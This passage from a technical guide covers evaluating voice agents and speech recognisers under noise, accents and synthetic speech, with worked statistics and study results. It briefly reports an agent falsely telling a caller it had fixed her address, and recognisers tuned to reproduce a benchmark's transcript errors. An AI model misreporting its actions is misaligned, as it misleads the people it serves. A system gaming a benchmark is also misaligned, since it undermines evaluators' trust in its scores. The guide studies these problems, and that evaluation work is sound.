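The evaluator can estimate W by running the clean condition twice. Suppose the two clean runs disagree on 16 of the 199 questions, and noisy runs are about equally variable. W is then 16/199, or 0.08. In the example B and W add up to about 0.14, so B is about 0.06. The standard error is 2.6 points with one run of each condition and 2.1 with three. More runs could never bring it below 1.7, because the 199 questions are only a sample of what users might ask. After about three runs, money is better spent on more questions. Counting three runs as 597 separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

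Repeated runs can also measure consistency. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* measures how often at least one of three runs succeeds and how often all three do. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task would score 97% and 34%. Customers who call only once will care about the average success rate, which is also the best score for measuring a drop.

### Absolute and relative drops

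In the example, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.4%, an absolute drop of 6 percentage points. Correct answers fell from 160 to 148, a relative drop of 7.5%. Wrong answers rose 31%, from 39 to 51. All three figures are correct, so a company could report whichever one suits its argument.

The choice between points and percentages can also reverse a comparison. In Tay and colleagues' tests, echo raised the average WER by 12 points on conversational English and by about 5 on read English. In percentage terms, the rise was larger on read speech, where the error rate more than doubled, than on conversation, where it rose by only 60%. Readers need the scores with and without echo to work out both kinds of figure.

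An ordinary relative drop doesn't allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions. An alternative is

relative drop above guessing = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − guessing score)

Random guessing on questions with four options gives an average score of 25%. If a model's score falls from 35% to 30%, it has dropped by 14%, but the model has lost half of its margin above guessing.

### Finding where the worst cases become unstable

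Tay and colleagues suggest accepting echo only up to the point where the 90th percentile of the WER starts to rise sharply. They call this point the "P90 elbow", and an evaluator can look for it with any distortion that can be tested at several levels.

One common way for software to find the elbow is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and pick the point furthest below it. Suppose the WER that one recording in ten exceeds is 10% with no echo, and 12%, 16%, 25% and 50% at reverberation times of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 seconds. A straight line from 10% to 50% passes through 20%, 30% and 40% at the three times in between. The curve is 8, 14 and 15 points below the line there, so the elbow is at 1.2 seconds.

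The elbow's position depends on the range tested. If the evaluator had stopped at 1.2 seconds, the line would have run from 10% to 25% and the elbow would have been at 0.8 seconds. The method also finds an elbow in a curve that rises only from 2% to 4%, where there is no serious failure. An evaluator should therefore test well beyond the expected conditions, place several levels around the elbow, and also set a maximum acceptable error rate. The method needs a graded score such as WER, because if each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the 90th percentile can take only those two values.

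### Matching whole conversations

A phone call is harder to repeat than a single question, because if noise makes the agent ask "Sorry, which street?", the rest of the call differs from the clean version.

*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called TRACE. The same agent attempts the same task with the original recording and with an altered copy, starting a new conversation each time. The simulated user follows the same rules for replying in both. In the paper's example, a user wants to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, and the altered copy has silence in place of "fifteen".

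Ivry and colleagues propose scoring the whole call as well as its result. An agent that sends the package to number 50 and later corrects the order reaches the goal but still fails, because it placed a wrong order. An agent that guesses "fifteen" without asking also fails. The evaluator also counts the extra turns the user needed, since a correct delivery after five repeated questions is poor service. The procedure has been illustrated only with invented results and not yet tried on real agents, but the proposed scores would reveal problems that measuring task completion alone misses.

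### τ-Voice

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested whole calls on a larger scale. They took 278 customer-service tasks (114 in retail, 50 in airline travel and 114 in telecoms) from a text-based test of AI agents. In one task, a caller wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address, but can't remember her email address. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines from a script, and ElevenLabs TTS reads them aloud. The agent and the caller exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so they can interrupt each other. The agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the caller whatever the task requires.

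In a call about the jigsaw, Google's agent made only one of the four necessary changes to the database. It never exchanged the jigsaw, and it falsely told the caller that it had corrected the address for her orders.

The "clean" condition has two American voices and no added noise. The "realistic" condition has five other voices, background noise at about 15 dB, a loud sound such as a car horn about once a minute, muffled speech and lost packets. The caller also coughs, interrupts and talks to other people. Both conditions use a telephone codec, so comparing them can't show how much harm the codec does.

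The test covered agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the three domains.

| Agent | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | – | – |
| xAI | – | 51 | 38 |
| OpenAI | – | 49 | 35 |
| Google | – | 31 | 26 |

Weaker reasoning probably explains part of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and GPT-4.1, which does not, is only 3 points ahead of the best voice agent on clean speech.

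Some tasks may also be faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original text version. Ray and colleagues used a later version, which may have fixed some of them. A task that no agent can pass lowers both the clean and realistic scores. It also makes the drop between them smaller, but it distorts the drop less than the scores themselves.

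### Which differences are firm

Ray and colleagues ran each retail condition twice. They averaged the two results for each task and used a paired permutation test with the Holm correction.

| Agent | Clean | Realistic | Absolute drop | Relative drop | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 67.5% | 43.0% | 24.6 points | 36% | below 0.001 |
| xAI | 50.0% | 36.8% | 13.2 points | 26% | 0.044 |
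| Google | 42.1% | 28.9% | 13.2 points | 31% | 0.026 |

All three drops are statistically significant, though xAI's only barely. These figures also cast doubt on the study's conclusion that Google's agent is the most robust. Over all three domains, Google lost only 17% of its clean score, compared with 24–28% for the others. But in retail, the only domain with two runs, it lost as many points as xAI and a larger share of its score. Its small overall loss comes from airline tasks, where its score rose from 28% to 30%, and telecoms, where it fell from 20% to 18%. In telecoms, it already failed four-fifths of its tasks with clean speech, so its score had little room to fall.

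Ray and colleagues added parts of the realistic condition to the clean retail calls, one group at a time, to find out which parts lowered performance. These results come from a single run.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
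| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

With 114 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.7 points. OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the clean tasks in this run but 67.5% over both runs, so it must have completed about 64% in the other. The two scores differed by about 7 points even though the tasks, the agent and the schedule of sound effects were the same.

The 2- to 4-point effects of noise and xAI's apparent gain from interruptions could therefore easily be due to chance. The 18-point loss that accents caused for xAI is much stronger evidence of a real effect. Even without pairing, its p-value is about 0.004, or about 0.04 after multiplying by nine to correct for the table's nine single-factor comparisons. OpenAI's 14-point loss from turn-taking has an unpaired p-value of about 0.03 and would not be significant after that correction. The evidence is weaker still for OpenAI's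 loss from accents and Google's from turn-taking, both 11 points. Pairing would probably strengthen all of these results.

With accents, xAI's agent lost 18 points and Google's lost 1. The 17-point difference between these drops is less certain than either drop. Its unpaired standard error is about 9 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. Accents probably affect the two agents differently, but one run is not enough to establish this.

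It's also uncertain whether accents were the cause. Ray and colleagues caution that their accent findings are "indicative rather than definitive" because the voices came from TTS. The descriptions they gave the software changed more than the accent. They described the Bengali caller as distracted and far away, the Senegalese one as hurried and annoyed, and the fifth "accented" voice as an American in her eighties. With only five voices, one badly rendered voice could account for much of xAI's loss. A better test would give each voice the same mood, pace and sound quality, and use several voices per accent.

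### Do the effects add up?

If the factors act independently, the evaluator can predict the combined score from the single-factor results, either by subtracting all the absolute drops from the clean score or by multiplying together the shares of successes that each factor leaves. For OpenAI's agent, noise left 94% of the clean score, accents 84% and turn-taking 80%, so the combination should leave 0.94 × 0.84 × 0.80, or 63%, of the clean score of 71%.

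| Agent | Predicted by adding drops | Predicted by multiplying shares | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| xAI | 32% | 31% | 39% |

For Google and OpenAI, multiplying the shares predicts the result almost exactly. xAI did better than either prediction, and better than it did with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly made up for the effect of accents. It's hard to see why a car horn in the background would make a caller with an accent easier to understand, and chance is a simpler explanation.

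The uncertainty in such a comparison is large because it involves five scores, and the clean score counts twice. If every score has a standard error of 4.7 points, the gap between the measured score and the additive prediction has a standard error of

4.7 × √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2²) = 13 points

xAI's gap is 7 points. Even if pairing halved the standard error, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The close matches for Google and OpenAI are partly luck for the same reason. To detect an interaction of 10 points, an evaluator would need several times as many tasks, or a simpler comparison of two factors. Until then, the combined condition has to be measured directly, because the single-factor results can't reliably predict it.

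### Who caused the failures

A simulated caller can make mistakes too. Two people examined 91 failed calls in τ-Voice and decided whether the agent or the caller had made the first serious error. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

| First serious error | Tasks passed in text but mostly failed with clean speech | Tasks mostly passed with clean speech but failed with realistic speech |
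| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent: reasoning or execution | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: misheard words | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: no response or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

The agent was at fault in 79% of the failures on the first group of tasks and 90% of those on the second. Many began when the agent misheard a name or email address, even one the caller had spelled out, and so could not find the customer's account. But only a third of the failures with realistic speech started with misheard words, so better speech recognition alone would not prevent most of them.

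These percentages may not apply to all the failed calls, because the reviewers looked only at tasks that fitted one of the two patterns. Some tasks in the second group may have succeeded with clean speech and failed with realistic speech by chance. Repeating the clean condition and reviewing the failures would show how common this is.

Nine failures out of 43 are enough to matter when the evaluator reports an absolute score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, describes one remedy in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. It discards calls in which the simulated caller contradicts its instructions and reruns them up to three times. An evaluator who does this should report the number of discarded calls for each condition, in case one condition loses many more than another.

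### Newer results

Voice agents have improved quickly since the first τ-Voice tests. *τ-voice*, a later post from Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 reached 67% in April 2026. The best score in the original study was 38% with realistic speech. Sierra attributes the jump to the reasoning xAI added to the model. Since reasoning helped so much without a change in the audio, the earlier agents' low scores can't have been due only to misrecognizing speech.

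Sierra keeps its official voices for τ-Voice private. Artificial Analysis also runs τ-Voice, but with its own voices, which it made from adapted descriptions. A developer should therefore compare models only within one evaluator's results.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to τ-Voice 2.0, which has 50 tasks per domain, uses a newer model as the caller and runs every task three times. The new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Version 2.0 has only two caller voices, so it can't replace the original's test of accents.

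Because so many calls failed at identification, researchers have also built a test for that step alone. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) has 200 short calls in which the agent usually has to obtain a single missing value. Artificial Analysis runs a 200-task test of the same kind in three audio conditions and counts a task as passed only if the agent gets the value right in all three. This is a sensible standard for a medication name, but a poor measure of the effect of noise, because random failures also lower the score. An agent that failed at random 10% of the time in every condition would score 73%.

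### Real British speakers with simulated faults

*Mind the Accent Gap* tested British financial assistants with real speakers. Researchers at the bank NatWest recorded 90 people in quiet conditions reading questions about spending and budgets, and kept 2,919 recordings. They added noise, echo and other faults with software, so each altered recording has an exact clean counterpart. The table shows the average WER across eleven versions of about seven speech recognisers.

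| Condition | WER |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echo | 9.8% |
| Noise, music or babble | 11.8% |
| Telephone | 12.9% |
| Competing speakers | 20.0% |
| Combined device and codec faults, with quieter speech | 28.6% |

The combined condition was the hardest. It uses its own device and codec settings, which the study doesn't test one at a time, so the results can't show whether the faults made each other worse or whether one of them caused most of the drop.

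The researchers passed each transcript to a language model, which had to turn the question into a database request with five fields, such as the time period and the shop. A request counted as correct only if all five matched the reference. WER correlated strongly with the share of correct requests for three of the four accent groups (−0.87 to −0.98), but only weakly for Scottish speakers (−0.29).

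The correlation for Scottish speakers is weak largely because of one version of Qwen3-ASR, which processed speech in one-second chunks. With only eleven points, one outlier can greatly weaken a correlation. This version's WER was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. Many of its errors, at least with competing speakers, were extra filler words that left the financial terms intact, so the language model could still produce the right request. Among the four versions of another recogniser, Nemotron, WER and correct requests remained closely related. The Scottish result is therefore a reason to be careful about judging that version of Qwen3-ASR by its WER, but only weak evidence that WER matters less for Scottish speech in general.

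Some small transcription errors led to seriously wrong answers. Recognisers sometimes turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about the last 60 days would confidently be given a total for 16 or six. When a question was badly garbled, the assistant usually did nothing, which at least lets the customer try again.

Even with clean speech, 21.9% of the requests were wrong. The study gives no score for the correct transcripts, so it's unclear how many of these errors the language model would have made anyway. Running the 200 written questions through the same model would provide that baseline with little extra work.

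## Comparing synthetic results with real recordings

Results from synthetic voices are useful only if they also hold for human speakers. Researchers can check this directly by having people say some of the same questions and comparing the scores. Those who have done so disagree about how far synthetic speech can be trusted, partly because they compared different things.

### The same questions in real and artificial voices

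People recorded VoiceBench's 200 CommonEval questions on their own devices. Chen and colleagues also had TTS software read these questions and gave both versions to six systems. The table shows each system's average score on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column is the rank correlation between a system's real and synthetic scores on individual questions.

| System | Real | Synthetic | Gain | Correlation |
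| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline with Llama 3.1 8B | 4.04 | 4.22 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DiVA | 3.54 | 3.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.46 | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.43 | 3.46 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| VITA | 2.15 | 3.21 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.02 | 2.23 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Every system did better with synthetic speech, but their order hardly changed. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

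tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Six systems form 15 pairs, and only DiVA and LLaMA-Omni changed places, so tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87. Their scores differed by less than a tenth of a point in both versions, so the swap may be due to chance.

Tau doesn't measure how far apart the systems' scores are. VITA ranked fifth on both real and synthetic speech, but it scored close to Qwen2-Audio on synthetic speech and barely above Mini-Omni on real speech. A developer with only the synthetic scores would have greatly overestimated how well VITA works for users. Chen and colleagues suspect that VITA's less thoroughly trained encoder copes badly with the noise in home recordings. The comparison can't confirm this, because the voice and the recording quality changed together.

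The correlations between real and synthetic speech on individual questions average 0.60, almost the same as the 0.58 between synthetic voices on the AlpacaEval questions. Replacing a person with a synthetic voice may therefore change the results for individual questions about as much as switching between two synthetic voices, although the two comparisons used different questions. VITA is again an exception, with a correlation of 0.39 between real and synthetic speech and 0.52 between synthetic voices.

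### False alarms and missed failures

In VoiceBench, synthetic speech was easier for models than real speech. Lau and colleagues found the opposite with older recognisers and text-to-speech (TTS) systems. The recognisers' average word error rate was 27% on synthetic speech and 10% on human speech. The study used recordings of 21,925 sentences from two collections of people reading books aloud, had four TTS systems read the same sentences, and ran the human and synthetic recordings through five recognisers. It counted a false alarm when a recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly but got the synthetic one wrong, and at least one other recogniser also got the synthetic one wrong.

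For four of the recognisers, false alarms made up 21–34% of all the synthetic clips. The paper's introduction describes these figures as shares of the failed clips, but its own counts show that they are shares of all clips. DeepSpeech, for example, had 18,230 false alarms in 87,700 clips, which is 21%. False alarms must therefore have made up a larger share of the failures. The fifth recogniser, Vosk, had only 13%, but it did so badly on one of the human collections that few of its failures could count as false alarms.

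The false alarm rate depended heavily on the TTS system. Espeak, whose sound quality the researchers rated 1.6 out of 5, caused false alarms in 32% of cases, compared with 17% for Google's TTS, which they rated 4.6. When the researchers listened to 500 false alarms, they often heard unclear consonants and word endings. Recognisers transcribed "officers" as "offices" and "asked" as "ask".

Lau and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the text alone which sentences tend to cause false alarms, and 98% of the sentences it flagged did. An evaluator could use such a program to decide which recordings to check first. Deleting all the flagged sentences would be risky, because some words that TTS software pronounces badly may also be hard to recognise when people say them.

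Synthetic tests can also miss failures, when the model understands the artificial voice but not a real person. VITA's results and the gap between real and synthetic child speech both suggest many missed failures. The usual check for false alarms is to have a person read the failed questions aloud. That check can't find missed failures because it skips the questions that the model answered correctly in the synthetic voice, so the evaluator also has to record a person reading some of those.

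Two other comparisons seem to contradict each other. *2M-BELEBELE* (Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that synthetic and human speech gave different results about recognisers. According to a summary in *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of its three recognisers was unreliable even in languages with plenty of training data. In the sycophancy study *Hearing is Believing?*, however, three people recorded 100 of the arithmetic questions, and their speech led to the same conclusions as TTS.

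Both comparisons are small. Three recognisers form only three pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.33. The check in the sycophancy study used 100 questions, which gives a percentage near 50 a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers describe the check as a test for obvious artefacts and recommend a broader one with more speakers, accents and recording conditions.

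These findings can all be true. Systems with very different scores usually keep their order when the voice changes, while systems with similar scores may swap places. Speech from a poor TTS system is harder for models than recordings of people reading books aloud, and speech from a good one is easier than questions recorded at home. The sycophancy study mainly measured whether a model gives in to a user, which may depend less on the voice once the model has understood the words. An evaluator therefore has to check whether synthetic results are reliable for the particular kind of claim they will be used to support.

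### Bringing a copy closer to the original

Tuncer and colleagues investigated which properties of real recordings are missing from synthetic speech. They took 507 recordings of Turkish sentences from Common Voice, a public collection that volunteers record on their own devices, and made a series of copies of each one:

1. A stock voice reads the sentence.
2. The stock voice closest in pitch to the speaker reads it.
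3. A clone of the speaker reads it, based on a different recording.
4. The clone also gets the original's recording channel, meaning its balance of frequencies, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression.
5. The clone, with the channel, also speaks at the original speed.

They also added the channel to the stock voice, to separate the channel's effect from the effect of cloning. To set an upper limit for cloning, they made clones from the same recordings they were copying.

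The data did not include speaker identities, so the researchers used speaker embeddings to find another recording that was probably by the same person. The gender labels agreed in all 265 cases where both recordings had one.

Six recognisers transcribed the originals and the copies, and a larger check used 19. The researchers compared the results at four levels and set the pass marks before calculating anything.

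| Level | What has to match | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | The order of the recognisers | Tau of at least 0.80, with at least 90% of the significantly different pairs in the right order |
| Absolute error | Each recogniser's WER | Within 2 points for at least 80% of recognisers |
| Sentence difficulty | Which sentences cause errors | Rank correlation of at least 0.60 and at most 20% false alarms |
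| Calibration | The real WER predicted from the synthetic one, using a formula fitted to the other recognisers | Average miss of at most 3 points |

A synthetic test can rank recognisers correctly even if its absolute error rates are wrong. For example, if every recogniser's WER is exactly 10 points lower on synthetic speech than on real recordings, the order doesn't change, and a calibration formula could recover the real WERs exactly by adding 10 points.

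### What a synthetic set is worth

Tuncer and colleagues also express the quality of a synthetic set as a single number, its worth. This is the number of random real recordings that would estimate the real error rate equally well. To calculate it, an evaluator needs the error rate on a large set of real recordings, which serves as the true rate. The evaluator then draws n of these recordings at random, many times over, and records how far each sample's error rate is from the true rate. The worth is the n at which

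average miss of n real recordings = miss of the synthetic set

Tuncer and colleagues average these misses over the recognisers. A good approximation for a single system is

worth = (0.8 × s / miss)²

where s is the standard deviation of the error rate between individual recordings. Suppose s is 30 percentage points. A synthetic set that misses the true rate by 6 points is worth 16 real recordings, and one that misses it by 3 points is worth 64. Making the synthetic set larger doesn't help if its voices are too easy, because the miss stays the same.

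The same synthetic set can be worth many real questions for one model and few for another. VITA's average on the synthetic CommonEval questions was 1.06 points too high. Scores from 1 to 5 that average 2.15 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.8, so by this formula the 200 synthetic questions were worth at most about two real ones for VITA. They were probably worth hundreds for Qwen2-Audio, whose average changed by only 0.03. Averaging this worth over several models can hide such differences.

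The table gives the results for three cloning systems. Sentence agreement is the rank correlation between real and synthetic WER across sentences, averaged over six recognisers.

| Synthetic speech | Sentence agreement | Worth, 6 recognisers | Worth, 19 recognisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XTTS stock voice | 0.38 | 9 | 10 |
| XTTS stock voice with channel | 0.35 | 45 | 43 |
| XTTS clone | 0.44 | 32 | 60 |
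| XTTS clone with channel | 0.44 | 19 | 22 |
| Chatterbox stock voice | 0.41 | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox stock voice with channel | 0.35 | 26 | 21 |
| Chatterbox clone | 0.55 | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox clone with channel | 0.50 | 122 | 70 |
| VoxCPM2 stock voice | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2 clone | 0.62 | 3 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2 clone with channel | 0.57 | 7 | 8 |
| The same real recordings | 1 | 251 | 309 |

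Tuncer and colleagues chose the 507 real recordings from a set of 743 because each had a matching speaker. The recordings are therefore not a random sample, and they provide less evidence than 507 randomly chosen ones would.

Cloning improved agreement on which sentences are hard. The gain was statistically significant for Chatterbox and VoxCPM2, but not for XTTS with six recognisers. The XTTS clones resembled the speakers least, and clones based on the target recordings themselves raised agreement significantly, to 0.51. A clone probably has to resemble the speaker quite closely to reproduce the difficulty of individual sentences. Matching only the pitch did not change agreement, and it lowered the worth of the XTTS voice from 9 to 5.

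Adding the recording channel mainly changed the overall error level, and it helped only when the synthetic speech was too easy. The WER on the XTTS stock voice was 5.7 points below the WER on the real recordings, and the channel reduced this gap to 1.8 points. The Chatterbox stock voice was already close to the real WER, so adding the channel made it too hard. The channel also made the XTTS clone too hard, probably because the clone had already copied some of the channel from its sample recording. Matching the speaking rate as well raised the clone's WER to 13.5 points above the real one, though this may only be because XTTS speaks less clearly when its speed is changed.

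VoxCPM2's clones agreed best with the real recordings on which sentences were difficult, but their speech was so clear that the WER was 10.2 points too low, and they were only as informative as 3 real recordings. They would be useful for finding difficult sentences, but would understate how often a recogniser fails.

The study mainly compares the XTTS stock voice, worth about 9 recordings, with the best copy, worth 70 to 122. Part of that gain comes from changing the software, because the best copy is a Chatterbox clone and Chatterbox's own stock voice was already worth 56 to 66. With 19 recognisers, cloning the speaker and matching the channel raised Chatterbox's figure only from 66 to 70. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 239 for the figure of 122.

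Cloning helped much more in VoxForge, another collection of Turkish read speech, where recording sessions identify the speakers. Chatterbox's stock voice was worth only 8 recordings there, its clones 52, and its clones with the channel 54. The same stock voice was worth 56 recordings in the first collection, so an evaluator can't assume that a TTS system's worth for one set of users will hold for another.

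Adding ordinary noise is easier than copying each recording's channel, but it worked less well. Noise at 20 dB raised the worth of the XTTS stock voice from 9 to 15, compared with 45 when the real channel was copied. For another engine, Piper, adding noise or echo raised the worth from 4 to between 31 and 39, but lowered sentence agreement from 0.48 to about 0.40. Noise can bring the average error rate close to that of real recordings even when the errors fall on different sentences.

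Perfect sentence-level agreement between synthetic and real speech is unrealistic, because even two versions of the same XTTS clones, generated with different random seeds, agreed with each other at only 0.69. The remaining differences from real speech were spread over many sentences and had almost no relation to speaking rate, background noise, pauses or how closely the clone resembled the speaker.

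### What the Turkish results leave open

All the speakers in both Turkish collections were reading aloud, so the study can't show how useful synthetic speech is when real users hesitate or correct themselves. Results from one language are also weak evidence about others, especially those for which text-to-speech works badly.

The study tested recognisers, and a model that answers questions may behave differently. As with garbled technical terms, a strong language model may make up for a large gap in WER. A small gap in WER can also accompany a larger gap on another task. In *Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS*, Bannò, Karanasou and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of learners of English and had each clone read a transcript of what that learner had said. A recogniser's WER was 12.0% on the learners and 11.0% on their clones. But when an audio model graded the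 speakers' English, its grades had a correlation of 0.68 with their true scores for the learners' recordings and only 0.57 for the clones.

The clones had evidently lost something that the audio model used but the recogniser did not need. The drop was much smaller (0.68 to 0.65) for another grader, which saw only the recogniser's transcripts. A matching WER is therefore weak evidence that an end-to-end assistant will treat real and cloned speakers the same way.

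### Correcting the result with a small real sample

An evaluator can use a small set of real recordings to correct the error rate from a much larger synthetic test. The steps are:

1. Choose questions at random from the synthetic test.
2. Have people from the intended group say them, on the devices and in the places where they would use the product.
3. Run the model on these recordings and on the synthetic versions of the same questions.
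4. Add the difference between the two error rates to the error rate on the whole synthetic test.

Suppose an assistant gets 8% of 2,000 synthetic questions wrong. The evaluator records people asking 100 of them, and the assistant gets 14% of the real recordings and 9% of their synthetic versions wrong. The corrected estimate is

8% + (14% − 9%) = 13%

The synthetic error rate was 9% on the 100 chosen questions and 8% on the whole test, so the chosen questions were probably a little harder than average. This is why the estimate is 13% rather than 14%.

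The uncertainty depends on how often the real and synthetic versions of a question gave different results. Suppose the pairs came out as follows.

| | Synthetic version right | Synthetic version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real version right | 82 | 4 |
| Real version wrong | 9 | 5 |

The results differ for 13 of the 100 pairs, and the standard error of the 5-point difference is

√((0.13 − 0.05²) / 100) = 3.6 percentage points

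The standard error from the 2,000 synthetic questions is only 0.6 points, so combining the two standard errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) still gives 3.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 20%. Ten times as many synthetic questions would hardly narrow this interval, but about 650 pairs would reduce the margin to 3 points either way.

The 100 real recordings alone would have given 14% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the synthetic test added no precision in this example. It would have helped if the assistant had failed on more of the same questions in both versions. With eight shared failures instead of five, the standard error would have been 2.7 points.

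When agreement is weak, the evaluator can apply only part of the adjustment for the harder questions. Half of it gives 14% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%), or 13.5%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Statisticians call this general approach prediction-powered inference. The best weight depends on how closely the real and synthetic results agree. With the best weight and a very large synthetic test, a real sample becomes as precise as one that is larger by a factor of

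1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between real and synthetic results for individual questions.

This reverses the order of the cloning systems in the Turkish study. If its rank correlations are close to r, 100 real recordings combined with VoxCPM2's clones would give an estimate as precise as about 162 real recordings would, compared with about 133 for the Chatterbox clones that had the highest worth. The order changes because worth penalizes a synthetic set for its whole gap in error rate, while an evaluator with a real sample can measure that gap and remove it. An evaluator therefore needs a set with high worth if they have no real recordings of the intended users, but should look for high sentence agreement if they can record some.

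A correction applies only to the model and condition for which the evaluator measured it. The correction for VITA would be far too large for Qwen2-Audio, and in the comparison of simulated and measured office echo, the gap also varied between recognisers. For a noise test, the evaluator can add the same noise to the real recordings and calculate a separate correction. This checks whether noise affects results with artificial voices as it does with real ones, but not whether the simulated noise is realistic.

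As with age groups, the number of speakers matters, so it's better to record 100 people asking one question each than 10 people asking 10 each. Tuncer and colleagues recommend using a small real sample to choose the cloning system and decide whether to add the channel. If the evaluator tries many versions and keeps the one that fits best, some of the good fit will be luck, so the final correction should come from a separate part of the sample. It's an open question how large the sample must be for the evaluator to pick the right version.

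### What to report

Tuncer and colleagues end with a checklist for anyone publishing recogniser results based on synthetic speech. The checklist also works for assistants if the evaluator replaces WER with answer quality or task completion.

| Item to report | What readers can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| TTS engine, voices, and whether they are clones | Whether the voices could favour some models |
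| A small set of real recordings from the intended use | Whether anyone checked the results against people |
| Agreement between the real and synthetic rankings, with an interval | Whether the order of the models can be trusted |
| The difference between the real and synthetic error rates for each model | Whether one model, like VITA, looks much better than it is |
| Agreement on individual sentences, and the false-alarm rate | Whether the test can identify particular weaknesses |
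| The worth of the synthetic set | How precisely its error rate can describe real use |

The number of real recordings a synthetic set is worth limits how precisely an evaluator can report a model's error rate. If the set is worth ten recordings, a figure of 8.3% is too precise, even if the set contains thousands of clips. In a stress test, the evaluator should also state which conditions the real recordings covered and how many people made them.

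### Cloned speakers can reveal tuning to a benchmark

Real recordings can also mislead if a model has learned to do well on one particular public collection. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* tested 11 recognisers for this, mainly on VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. VoxPopuli's official transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, they often leave out an opening "Thank you, Mr President" that is clearly audible. A recogniser therefore scores better if it copies these mistakes than if it writes what the speaker said.

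The researchers found 1,113 such mistakes by looking for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the official transcript in the same way. The six recognisers with the best scores on VoxPopuli (WERs of 5.4–5.8%) copied 18–30% of the mistakes, while the others copied at most 10%. Given only the opening words, these six wrote the missing greeting 67–100% of the time, but given the full recording, they almost never did. They could evidently recognise the words but left them out when the rest of the recording sounded like VoxPopuli.

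To find out what triggered the copying, the researchers had cloned and stock voices read the same sentences. Clones of speakers from the VoxPopuli test set triggered it about as often as the real recordings did. Each of these clones imitated a different person from the one in the original recording, so memorised pairings of speaker and sentence don't explain the result. Many of the recognisers copied much less often with stock voices. Clones of people who spoke in the Parliament in June 2026, after all the models had been trained, often gave results closer to those of the stock voices.

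In another test, the researchers replaced a spoken number with silence and measured how much the surrounding sound helped each recogniser predict the number, compared with complete silence. For Cohere's recogniser, this measure was 1.52 on the real recordings, 1.26 with clones of benchmark speakers, 0.92 with clones of new speakers and 0.54 with a stock voice. For Whisper, it was higher with artificial voices than with the real recordings, so synthetic speech doesn't lower the measure for every recogniser.

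An evaluator can repeat this comparison by having three groups of voices read the same sentences: clones of benchmark speakers, clones of new speakers from a similar source, and stock voices. If a model does much better with the benchmark clones, or copies more of the benchmark's mistakes, its public score is probably too high. Listeners should confirm that all three groups are equally clear. A negative result doesn't rule out tuning, because different tests detect it in different models. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, by several of the same researchers, reports that most of the 11 recognisers showed signs of tuning on at least one test.

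The cause of the copying is still unclear. About 40% of the speakers in the public version of the VoxPopuli test set also appear in its training set, but the recognisers copied no more mistakes for these speakers than for the others. Developers may have picked the model versions that scored best on the benchmark, or the models may have learned its patterns from training data in some other way.

Tuning can distort stress tests based on public recordings. Noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall WER, but with it Canary-Qwen copied only 3% of the mistakes in the official transcripts, down from 22%. Such mistakes affect about 3% of the words in those transcripts, so this change alone would raise the recogniser's measured WER by roughly half a point. An evaluator would count that as harm from the noise, although the recogniser's output had become more faithful to what people said. Half a point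 is also more than the difference in WER between the best and sixth-best recognisers. Cohere's recogniser copied just as many mistakes with noise as without, so the distortion does not affect all models equally.

Cloning people the evaluator has recorded is therefore safer than cloning speakers from a well-known collection. The Turkish study used public recordings, and one of its six recognisers had been fine-tuned on Common Voice, which may have made the real recordings easier for that recogniser. The cloning results also held on VoxForge, where this problem doesn't arise.

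### Tests built on real speech

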